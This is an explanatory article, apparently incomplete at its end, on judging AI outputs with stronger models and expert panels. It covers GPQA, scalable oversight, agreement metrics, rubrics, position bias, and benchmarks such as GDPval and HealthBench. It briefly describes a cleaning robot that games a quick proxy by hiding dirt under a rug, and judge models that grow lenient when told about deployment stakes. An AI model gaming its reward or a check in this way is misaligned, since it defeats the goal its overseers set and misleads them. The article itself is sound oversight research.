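# Using Stronger Models and Expert Panels to Judge AI Outputs That People Cannot Reliably Evaluate

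## Why evaluation is handed to someone else

Evaluating an AI system means deciding how good its outputs are. For most of the field's history, people did this by rating the outputs themselves or by writing down the right answers in advance so that a program could compare. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* gives the typical example of a fraud-detection model that counts as good if it matches professional fraud analysts. This works as long as the people doing the rating can tell a good output from a bad one. When they can't, a developer can hand the grading to a more trusted evaluator, usually a stronger AI model, a selected panel of experts, or some combination. The *judge* is whoever or whatever does the scoring, and the *candidate* is the AI system being evaluated.

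Developers use scores to measure models and to train them. Measurement includes comparing two versions of a model, ranking models on a public leaderboard, and deciding whether a system is fit to release. In one training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers, and developers train a second model to predict those picks. They then train the candidate model to increase the predicted score, called the *reward*. Bai and colleagues note in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that this method usually requires tens of thousands of human choices, and that it had already moved a step away from direct human oversight because the reward comes from a model. A wrong score used for measurement misinforms whoever reads the result, while one used for training changes the candidate, which learns to produce more of whatever earned the reward.

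### Where ordinary evaluators fail

The best-known figures come from GPQA, a set of very hard four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues built with domain experts. Guessing gets 25%. Highly skilled people from outside the field reached 34% with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question, according to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). The organisers offered large bonuses for correct answers, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Experts answering questions in their own domain reached 65%. According to a post by the benchmark's makers on an NYU site, experts acknowledged a mistake in a quarter of the cases where they disagreed with the question's writer, and correcting for these mistakes raises their figure to 74%.

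Those human scores are historical. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. That score can't be compared directly with the experts' 65%, because the human percentages cover the wider question set, and Diamond kept only questions that the experts could handle and most non-experts missed. The model's lead over non-experts still holds, since that filtering could only have lowered their score.

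GPQA tested whether people could answer questions, while *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether they could judge someone else's answers. Its 192 online participants answered two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They answered first alone, then again after questioning a GPT-3.5 model that they knew to be right most of the time but not always. They scored 55% alone and 71% after the conversation. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by always agreeing with it. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. In a second study, participants who researched a model's claims online grew more confident in its answers, including the incorrect ones.

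On open-ended work the trouble takes another form. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people complete three tasks with one of six models, after a landing page had described the model accurately, oversold it or undersold it. Three tasks of hands-on use narrowed the gap in ratings between the oversold and undersold groups but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model and not on the description. Changes in a participant's opinion followed whether the model had met expectations, with no detectable link to how good the work was. (GPT-5 graded that work, against a *rubric*, or written list of criteria. The researchers themselves had handed the judging to a model, and checked a subset against human raters.)

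### From too little time to too little skill

Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot reliably check unaided. The term originally had a narrower meaning, covering tasks that people could judge but did not have time to check carefully for every training example. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its designers want it to maximise how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Because such inspections take too long to repeat throughout training, the designers rely on a quicker measure, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can score well by sweeping the mess under a rug. The paper proposed ways to supplement a few careful evaluations with many quick ones.

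By 2022 the concern had shifted to whether supervisors had enough skill to judge a system's work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents the 2016 definition alongside one from Bowman and colleagues (2022), which covers systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of what the task requires. Proposals for that harder case date back to 2018 and include debate, in which two models argue before a weaker judge. GPQA belongs to this line of work because its creators wanted questions hard enough for realistic oversight experiments, according to *Safetywashing* (2024). However, *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using these oversight protocols in production.

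### What makes a judge trustworthy

When people cannot reliably evaluate an AI's outputs, the simplest response is to have a stronger model or a panel of experts grade them. This is not enough on its own, because someone still has to show why the new judge deserves more trust than the old one. The new judge must be competent, be independent of the model it evaluates, and have no incentive to mislead.

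Competence means getting this kind of verdict right, which a general reputation does not guarantee. An expert's competence often has to be assessed by subfield. Developers usually show a model's competence by comparing its verdicts with human ones, but *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) objects that researchers collect those human verdicts so inconsistently that a match with them proves less than it seems to. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) recommends choosing and training human judges carefully, but says this will probably not be enough for the hardest research tasks, because human judgement itself has limits.

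A judge is independent if its mistakes do not come from the same source as the candidate's. A model that grades its own answers is not independent. Experts can also lose their independence if they consult the candidate while grading, or if they read its answer first and drift towards it, as Recchia's participants did.

Incentives can bias model judges as well as human ones. An expert who earns a fixed fee per item has a reason to hurry, and one employed by the candidate's developer may have a reason to be lenient. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in models in *Context Over Content*. They had three judge models label the same 1,520 responses, some safe and some harmful, and changed only one sentence in the instructions, about what would follow from the scores. The largest shift came from a version of DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 33.1% of borderline-harmful answers as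 unsafe under neutral instructions and 23.3% when told that high scores would put the candidate in front of millions of users. Verdicts became more lenient or stayed level in 58 of the 72 comparisons, though counting ties makes the trend look somewhat stronger than it was. The team searched 4,560 written reasoning traces and found no mention of the consequences. A sensible grader would have become stricter on hearing about millions of users, so the leniency doesn't look strategic, and the researchers suspect a trained habit of avoiding conflict. Whatever the cause, the practical lesson is to keep such information away from the judge.

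### Stronger, equal or weaker

The competence a judge needs depends on the candidate. The *capability gap* is how much better or worse the candidate is than the judge at the task.

A judge stronger than the candidate is like a teacher marking homework. When a company grades a small, cheap model with its best one, for example, the errors that remain come mostly from bias or carelessness. A judge about as strong as the candidate can solve roughly as many of the problems but may well fail on the same ones, so a shared mistake passes as a correct answer. Huyen compares a judge weaker than the candidate to a student assessing the teacher's solution. The non-experts who attempted GPQA would be in that position if they judged any current leading model. Every model judge available on the day a developer finishes its most capable system is, in a sense, in the same position, since by definition no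 stronger model exists to grade it.

The gap in ability between judge and candidate depends on the task and changes over time. A panel of chemists may know much more than a candidate model about laboratory procedure but less about quantum computation, and a judge that was comfortably stronger than the candidate can become weaker than it after a single new release.

### Judging against producing

A weaker judge can still be useful, because judging an answer can be easier than producing one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku as an example. Solving the puzzle means trying many candidate numbers against the constraints, but checking a completed grid is trivial, so someone who couldn't solve the puzzle can still check the solution.

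*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes the reasoning more exact. If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a proposed answer by comparing it with their own. The reverse does not hold, because someone who can only check would have to try possible answers one at a time until one passed. But the advantage of checking over producing shrinks as the number of acceptable answers grows, because a producer needs to find only one of them, perhaps an easy one, whereas a judge has to rule on any answer submitted, including borderline ones.

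Judging a long research report is not easier than writing one. An AI search agent can write a report with hundreds of claims, and checking a single claim against the scientific literature can take hours. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check reports on questions from fields in which each had published. The researchers hid claims whose status they already knew among the others, most of them with a planted error, and told the specialists that full pay depended on hidden tests. The specialists judged 60.8% of these claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% when they instead ruled on disputes in which a model had proposed a verdict with evidence, although this took four rounds and progressively better models. This suggests that the difficulty of judging depends a good deal on what material the judge is given.

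Advanced mathematics falls somewhere in between. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models checked each step of their own solutions, and they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. That is encouraging, but the test is easy to pass, because a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures. For plain facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that models check better than they produce only when their exposure to the fact falls within a certain range.

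A weaker judge can evaluate a stronger system when checking an output is easier than producing it, so on such tasks people can keep supervising a system after it surpasses them. Otherwise, the judge must be at least as capable as the system it evaluates, and there may be no such judge for the best current system.

### Measuring the judge

A developer tests a judge by comparing its verdicts with the *ground truth*, the correct verdict on each output, which comes from an answer key, a mechanical check or the best expert judgement available. Ground truth based on expert judgement contains errors. GPQA reports 74% agreement among experts and interprets this to mean that up to 26% of the questions in its full set might be flawed.

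Suppose a candidate gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and a judge accepts or rejects each one.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Answer is wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

The *agreement rate* is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth. The judge in the table correctly accepted 88 answers and correctly rejected 2, so its agreement rate is 90%. A judge that accepted everything without reading it would have scored the same. The judge in the table also accepted 8 of the 10 wrong answers, and each of those verdicts is a *false positive*, a verdict that accepts a wrong output. If this judge is used for measurement, the candidate's accuracy appears to be 96% when it is actually 90%. If it is used for training, it rewards four out of every five wrong answers.

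*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the verdicts were unrelated to the truth. Here the judge accepts 96% of answers and 90% are right, so by chance it would accept a right answer 0.96 × 0.90 = 86.4% of the time and reject a wrong one 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4% of the time. That makes pₑ 0.868 and kappa 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the score of the judge that accepts everything.

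*Macro-F1* deals with the same problem by giving the two verdicts equal weight. Each verdict's score is twice the number of matches, divided by the sum of the number of times the judge gave that verdict and the number of times it was the correct one. Acceptance scores 176/186, or 0.95, and rejection scores 4/14, or 0.29. Macro-F1 is their average, 0.62.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) calls the gap between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation". In the table, the gap is 0.66. Published judges mostly do better than this invented one. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies comparing model judges with human experts, but it also cites a case where raw agreement was 80% and kappa was only 0.59.

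Kappa can also mislead. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that it is the wrong measure when the ground truth is known, and that it can fall sharply when one class is rare, even if the judge identifies that class well. For example, if 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a judge that catches 9 of them but mistakenly rejects 50 good answers has a kappa of 0.25. That is practically the same as the kappa of the judge in the table, which caught 2 of 10. The false positive rate should therefore be reported separately, whichever summary figure is used.

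Real judges can also err mostly in one direction. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of whether workplace AI agents misuse sensitive information, compared its model judge with the majority verdict of three human annotators and found 88% agreement. In 38 of the 43 disagreements, the human majority saw the agent use sensitive information and the judge did not. These errors do not cancel out, so the judge will underestimate the leak rate however many outputs it grades.

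## How a stronger model grades an answer

A developer who uses a model as a judge sends it a prompt containing the question, the candidate's answer and the grading instructions, then extracts a score or a choice from its reply. The prompt may also include a rubric and a *reference answer*, which is a trusted solution to the question.

The instructions most often ask the judge either to score one answer or to compare two and pick the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both methods. Either kind of prompt can include a reference answer. Developers who have a rubric can also ask for a yes or no on each criterion. *TrustJudge* (2025) prints a typical prompt for comparing two answers. It tells the judge to consider qualities such as accuracy and depth, explain its comparison briefly, and finish with a letter in square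 brackets, using A or B for the better answer and C for a tie.

A short program then turns the replies into numbers. For comparisons, it might calculate the share each model wins, counting a tie as half a win. For scores, it has to find the number in each reply and handle replies that have none. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, required each judge to return a score and a written justification in a fixed format, and allowed up to two retries. If a score was still missing, they recorded whichever value was farthest from the physicians' score, so that failing to answer could not improve a judge's results. Because a model can reply differently to the same prompt, developers often repeat the grading several times and take the average or the majority verdict.

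Comparing answers in pairs takes many more judgments as the number of models grows, since ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring each answer separately takes far fewer, but Zheng and colleagues note that it can miss small differences between answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift if the developer changes the judge.

### A weighted rubric, worked through

A rubric lets an answer earn partial credit. For example, Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) built BigFinanceBench, a set of 928 financial-research tasks, each with a reference answer and a rubric that assigns points to separate steps of the derivation. An answer can earn points for using the right source and accounting period even if the final figure is wrong.

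Some rubrics also subtract points for harmful content. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to take for a sprained ankle. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding. The chatbot replies that up to 1,200 mg a day is fine, that ice will help, and that a pharmacist can answer further questions. The judge checks this reply against an invented rubric with four criteria.

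| Criterion | Points | Judge's verdict | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding | +5 | No | 0 |
| Refers the person to a doctor or pharmacist | +3 | Yes | +3 |
| Suggests ice, rest or another measure without drugs | +2 | Yes | +2 |
| Presents a dose of ibuprofen as safe for this person | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The total is 1 point. A perfect answer would total 10, so the developer divides by 10 and gets a score of 0.1. A "yes" on the last criterion lowers the score because that criterion is negative. Without it, or if the judge mistakenly answered "no" to it, this dangerous answer would have scored 0.5. An answer that gave only the dose would total −4, which the developer could keep as −0.4 or raise to zero.

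### Splitting the grade into yes/no questions

A judge that gives one overall score has to decide for itself what matters and how much. Yes/no criteria settle that in advance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind at Google, called RubricsTree, for grading AI health assistants. Its criteria, more than 100 of them, form a tree that runs from broad areas down to specific checks. A model works down the tree and selects the checks relevant to the user's question. The judge then marks each selected check 1 or 0, and the score is

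S = Σ wᵢfᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where fᵢ is the mark on check i and wᵢ is its weight. Each branch divides its weight equally among the items below it. If the tree has four main branches, a check that shares its branch with four others weighs 1/4 × 1/5 = 0.05, and one that shares its branch with a single other check weighs 0.125. Nobody has to tune the weights by hand, but a check's weight then depends on the shape of the tree, whatever the medical consequences of failing it.

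Zhang and colleagues compared RubricsTree with an earlier method, already used in industry, that scored answers against general principles. Six experts graded the same material. Kappa with the experts was 0.787 for RubricsTree and 0.431 for the earlier method. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely numerical scores match (1 is a perfect match), was 0.876 for RubricsTree and 0.291 for the earlier method. Splitting the grade may not explain all of these large differences, because RubricsTree also had new criteria written with a physician's help. Only one of the six experts was a physician, and the panel was only "mostly disjoint" from the one that wrote the criteria. The selection step matched the experts' choice of relevant checks about 81% of the time, and a safety check that it leaves out cannot lower the score.

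### Swapping the order

When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect its choice. Zheng and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. They then asked judges to compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65% of the pairs. An early version of Claude did so for only 24%, and favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. Those models are long out of date, and the test was hard because people could not always tell the answers apart either.

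The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and declare a winner only if the same answer wins both times. Otherwise the result is a tie. Randomising the order takes half as many runs. Individual verdicts remain biased, but the effect tends to cancel out over many comparisons. The *TrustJudge* prompt tells the judge to ignore the order, though a developer still has to swap the answers to find out whether the instruction worked.

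### What the judge needs to see

Even a very capable judge can miss an error if the prompt leaves out the material that would reveal it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a question about the typical cost of adding a storey to a home. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also had the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of prices per square foot.

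Kumar and colleagues then tested three judges with and without the source documents, using a public collection of claims that people had already checked against those documents. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone. Random guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so the worst judge with the source did far better than the best judge without it.

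On another dataset, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors that it found with the full source. Placing the true source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the judge's performance by 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document did more harm, raising the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. These measurements are more reliable than the theory that the researchers built around them, because only 32 of the 81 predictions that they wrote down in advance and tested met the numerical threshold they had set.

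Sometimes the developer does not have the relevant material to put in the prompt. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two such situations. An agent may report that it has fixed a program, which the judge can confirm only by running the program, or an answer may depend on a fact the judge does not know, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. A judge with tools can look for the evidence itself. It decides what to check, runs a search or some code, adds the result to its evidence, and repeats until it is ready to give a verdict.

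*FrontierFinance* (2026), which tests AI agents on long financial-modelling tasks, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its judge. The judge can query the US database of company filings and read the candidate's spreadsheets, so it can compare a revenue figure with the company's own filing. But tools do not improve every kind of grading. You et al. compared five tool-using or multi-agent judges on three benchmarks that mostly measure agreement with people's preferences, and found uneven gains. These benchmarks may understate the value of tools, because looking things up does little to show which of two answers people prefer.

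### Why the judge's own ability matters

A judge still needs to be strong even when it has the right material. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge can grade an answer to a question it cannot answer itself. They wrote 160 difficult questions on business and finance, added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, and had six models answer all 200. Analysts with finance degrees marked the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect, three analysts to each response. Five of the models then judged the same responses, and each verdict was the majority vote of five runs.

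The judges graded answers under three conditions: with no reference answer, with a reference the judge had generated itself, and with one a person had written or corrected. The table shows how closely three of the judges agreed with the analysts, measured by kappa and split by whether the judge had itself answered the question correctly.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
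|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Without a reference, all three judges were much worse at grading answers to questions they had got wrong themselves, and Phi 4 did little better than chance. An overall average can hide this if the judge answers most of the questions correctly. Another judge, Yi 1.5 34B, was an exception. Its agreement was low whether or not it had answered the question correctly.

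A correct reference nearly closed the gap. With human references, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the analysts more closely than GPT-4o did with model-written ones. Some of this gain may have arisen because the analysts had the same references when they marked the responses. The team discarded the 13% of cases on which the analysts reached no clear verdict, so the figures provide little evidence about answers that experts would dispute.

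GPT-4o's reference answers worked about as well as human-written ones once people had confirmed that they were correct, so a developer can save effort by checking model-written references instead of writing new ones. Skipping the check is risky. GPT-4 wrote all 40 references in the existing benchmark, and 15 were wrong or inconsistent. A slightly wrong reference led judges to reject correct answers, and was sometimes worse than a reference answer for an unrelated question. Using a judge's own answers as references also strengthened its self-preference, the tendency to overrate its own work.

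A correct reference can also make grading worse when a question has many good answers. Kumar and colleagues asked judges to find errors in news summaries. Seeing the original article improved the judges' precision, the share of their complaints that point to a real error, but adding a correct reference summary erased 82% of that improvement. The judges may have treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes. On questions with a single answer, a reference helped, as it did for Krumdick and colleagues.

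### From chat to expert work

The idea that a strong model can replace human graders owes much to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues released in 2023. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with human graders on 85% of comparisons, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, these figures fall to 66% and 63%.

The result does not extend to expert material. The questions covered general chatbot use, such as writing a travel blog about Hawaii, and the graders chose the answer they preferred without having to establish that a diagnosis or a legal argument was correct. Most graders were graduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts because they were more skilled than typical online workers. Agreement also depended on how different the two models were, rising from 70% for closely matched models to almost 100%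 for very unequal ones. For a developer choosing between two similar versions of a strong model, agreement would be at the lower end of that range.

Later tests on professional work gave mixed results. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. Another model graded their work, and its marks differed substantially from the official examiners'. In finance, model judges agreed with experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, which was only about 71% of the time. *ICBCBench* (2026) reports that judges with expert-written rubrics matched human experts on 72.9% of comparisons between financial reports, against 71.1% among the experts, in a small sample of 15 questions. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) used its own scoring method and found similar rates, 73.3% against 71%.

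The most detailed comparison comes from medicine. In September 2026, Buckley and colleagues released PrecepTron, a judge trained to grade as physicians do, along with the data behind it. The data came from seven earlier studies and included 5,250 responses by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Eleven physicians had given them 9,217 scores. The team tested eight models on these responses, giving each one the published scoring rubric but no training on physicians' scores.

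They then tuned one of the eight, the openly available Qwen3-32B. For each scoring scheme, they trained a small add-on to the model on responses from 2 to 46 cases per task and tested it on cases it had not seen. Most responses had high scores, so they repeated the low-scoring examples to keep the judge from learning to always give the most common score. The table shows how often each judge's score was within one point of the physicians' on a five-point scale, or within 10% on the other scales.

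| Task | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-32B, untuned | PrecepTron | Between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in published hospital cases | 87% | 74% | 83% | 82% | 92% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 30% | 28% | 68% | 46% | 61% | 67% |
| Treatment and management decisions | 71% | 84% | 80% | 72% | 80% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 75% | 82% | 78% | 76% | 81% | 77% |
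| Emergency-department diagnosis | 87% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% | 88% |

No untuned model matched the physicians on all five tasks, and none was consistently strict or lenient. Claude gave the published hospital cases an average of 71%, compared with the physicians' 88%, but it gave the emergency cases higher scores than the physicians did. A developer therefore couldn't correct its scores by adding a fixed number of points. The three commercial models, all of which now have stronger successors, also disagreed with each other, with average scores on the diagnostic-reasoning task ranging from 57% to 74%.

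Tuning improved Qwen3-32B on every task, by 4 to 15 percentage points. On diagnostic reasoning, the gain from 46% to 61% took only 93 scored responses from two cases. Putting scored examples in the prompt was less reliable, and on the consultation notes it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%. PrecepTron matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians on three tasks but fell well short of it on management decisions.

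Buckley and colleagues also measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On that measure, PrecepTron trailed the untuned Claude model on three of the five tasks. On the emergency cases, tuning lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60, although the percentage in the table rose. The comparison with physicians may also favour the models slightly, because the models were compared with a final score, often one that several physicians had agreed on or the average of their scores, while individual physicians were compared with each other.

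### Agreement and validity

A judge can agree with experts and still measure the wrong thing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* makes this objection using measurement theory, the branch of social science that studies whether a score reflects what it is supposed to. Agreement with human graders shows that the two sets of scores rise and fall together, but not that they cover everything that matters or distinguish between separate qualities. Model judges often confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance. The paper looks at a well-known set of human-graded summaries that researchers use to validate model judges. Three studies gave their judges three different instructions for grading fluency, on scales that included 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, although the human graders had used 1 to 5.

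Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the beginning of each medical case and had PrecepTron grade the answers. On all four of the diagnostic-reasoning cases they tested, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available points after reading 50 tokens, or about 40 words. The researchers suspect that the rubrics reward good guesses as well as careful reasoning. If so, a judge that copied the physicians' scoring perfectly would reward the guesses too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) similarly argues that judges trained on human grades inherit the biases and inconsistencies of the people who gave them.

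One reply is that the objection is about the rubric and the experts. A rubric that rewards guessing does so whether a person or a model applies it, and agreement with the panel is the right measure of whether a model can take over the panel's grading. Buckley and colleagues claim no more than this. They used PrecepTron to regrade five published studies and reproduced the main findings, but they say this reapplies each study's standard without testing whether the standard was sound.

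Developers can also test a judge without relying on anyone's opinion of quality. Zhang and colleagues gave a health assistant false readings, such as invented blood-pressure values, and checked whether its answers then scored lower. RubricsTree gave a lower score at least 97% of the time in each type of query, while the earlier method did so only 48% to 59% of the time. Krumdick and colleagues likewise used questions with definite answers. Such tests are good evidence of validity, but they require someone to know in advance which answer is worse. Where nobody does, agreement with experts may be the best evidence available, though its value depends on how well the experts can judge the answers.

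### When no stronger model exists

Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a developer can trust a judge's verdict on a question only if the judge can answer the question itself or has a correct reference answer. A stronger model can often answer the questions on which it grades a weaker one. The strongest model has no stronger model to grade it, and it is least able to grade itself on the questions it gets wrong.

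GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, more than any other model in the study. On the questions it got wrong, its own reference answers raised kappa only from 0.21 to 0.24, while human references raised it to 0.67. Those first two figures already come from a majority vote over five runs, so more repetition was unlikely to help. For questions the strongest model can't answer, the correct answer has to come from somewhere else, usually from people who know the field.

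## How an expert panel grades an answer

Experts can grade answers that no available model can check, but a single expert can easily misjudge them. A heart specialist may have to grade an answer about kidneys, recognise the style of a product they dislike, or interpret "adequate" more strictly than a colleague does. To guard against such problems, the organisers of a panel screen its members, write down what a good answer contains, hide which output came from an AI, and collect the scores separately before dealing with disagreements.

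### Comparing unlabelled work: GDPval

GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of whether models can do professional work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, and each is based on something a professional had produced at work, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

The experts who wrote the tasks needed at least four years of experience in their occupation, and had 14 on average. Their résumés had to show promotion, professional recognition and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The interview and background check guard against people who have less experience than their résumés suggest, while the training and quiz guard against accomplished professionals misunderstanding the project's requirements.

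OpenAI brought in more people from the same occupations to grade the results. Each grader received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work, at least one by a professional and the rest by models. The grader ranked the pieces and wrote down the reasons. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, each model did every task three times and three people graded each attempt, which gave nine comparisons per task. A comparison took over an hour on average.

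Removing the labels guards against graders who favour people over machines, or one company over another. This was especially important because OpenAI was testing its own models alongside its competitors'. The team removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content of the work unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok, so a grader who knew these products could have guessed which one had produced the work. Still, a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, came first, with graders ranking its work as equal to or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

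The written reasons also showed why the models lost, which the rankings alone would not have done. When the team sorted the reasons, they found that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often for not following the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting.

Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI also trained an automated grader to imitate them, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time. That looks nearly as good, but agreement rates understate differences in accuracy. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer and that graders make mistakes independently. If each expert is right with probability p, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

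p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71,

which gives p = 0.82. Even a flawless grader would agree with one of these experts only 82% of the time. An automated grader that agrees with them 66% of the time would be right in about 75% of comparisons, seven points behind the experts instead of five. Many real comparisons have no single right answer, so these numbers are only illustrative. They do show that the 71% is not a ceiling for a good judge. OpenAI, for its part, still recommends human experts and does not consider the automated grader a full substitute.

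A verdict of "as good as a professional" also depends on which tasks the panel grades. GDPval gives complete instructions for each task and leaves out work that needs proprietary software or conversations with other people. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare AI work with a paid freelancer's on projects such as animation, architecture and 3D design. Fable 5, a much newer model than any in the GDPval study, matched or beat the freelancer on 15.8% of the projects, the highest rate measured on the index at the time.

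### Writing the standard down: HealthBench

GDPval's graders decided for themselves what made one piece of work better than another. With a rubric, more of the criteria are set in advance. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. An answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one.

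Physicians have to write each rubric only once. A model, GPT-4.1, can then check any number of answers against it, which lets people without medical training apply the physicians' judgement. Agnoli and colleagues, who had no clinicians among their coders, used this method to check 41,180 criteria for the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Where the rubric listed a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews made it.

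Such results depend on GPT-4.1 applying the rubrics as a physician would. OpenAI had tested this by comparing the model's grades with physicians' grades, and Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians at a macro-F1 of 0.707, compared with 0.681 between physicians.

A model can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other without grading better than a panel of them. If two physicians each apply a criterion correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree with each other 68% of the time. A judge that made no mistakes would agree with each of them 80% of the time. So a judge can exceed the physicians' agreement rate just by making fewer random mistakes than one physician, or by sharing a bias that most of them have. The comparison is with individual physicians, and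 a panel that pools its members' verdicts should do better than any one of them.

The 0.681 is also rather low for graders who had the criteria in front of them. A rubric narrows what they can disagree about, but they still have to use judgement, because an answer can meet a criterion by implication or only in part.

### When the rubric asks for too much

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test for Chinese medicine, built at Alibaba. It has 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes/no criteria. In a pilot, the team found that most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria. Too few missed important content, and too many spread the score over minor details. A second physician reviewed every case, and senior clinicians audited about a fifth of the cases that passed an initial screening.

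The team then tested the rubrics on doctors, which few rubric designers do. Physicians from leading hospitals wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded those answers. On average, the answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or 34%.

It seems more likely that the physicians scored lower because a list of everything relevant to a case measures thoroughness, and practising doctors do not write down everything relevant, than because they wrote poor answers. Across the full set, the models in the study met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria, as graded by a model judge that was stricter than the physicians. A model can therefore outscore doctors on this kind of rubric by including more of the relevant points, but it remains unclear whether its advice is better for the patient.

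### Adding up the points

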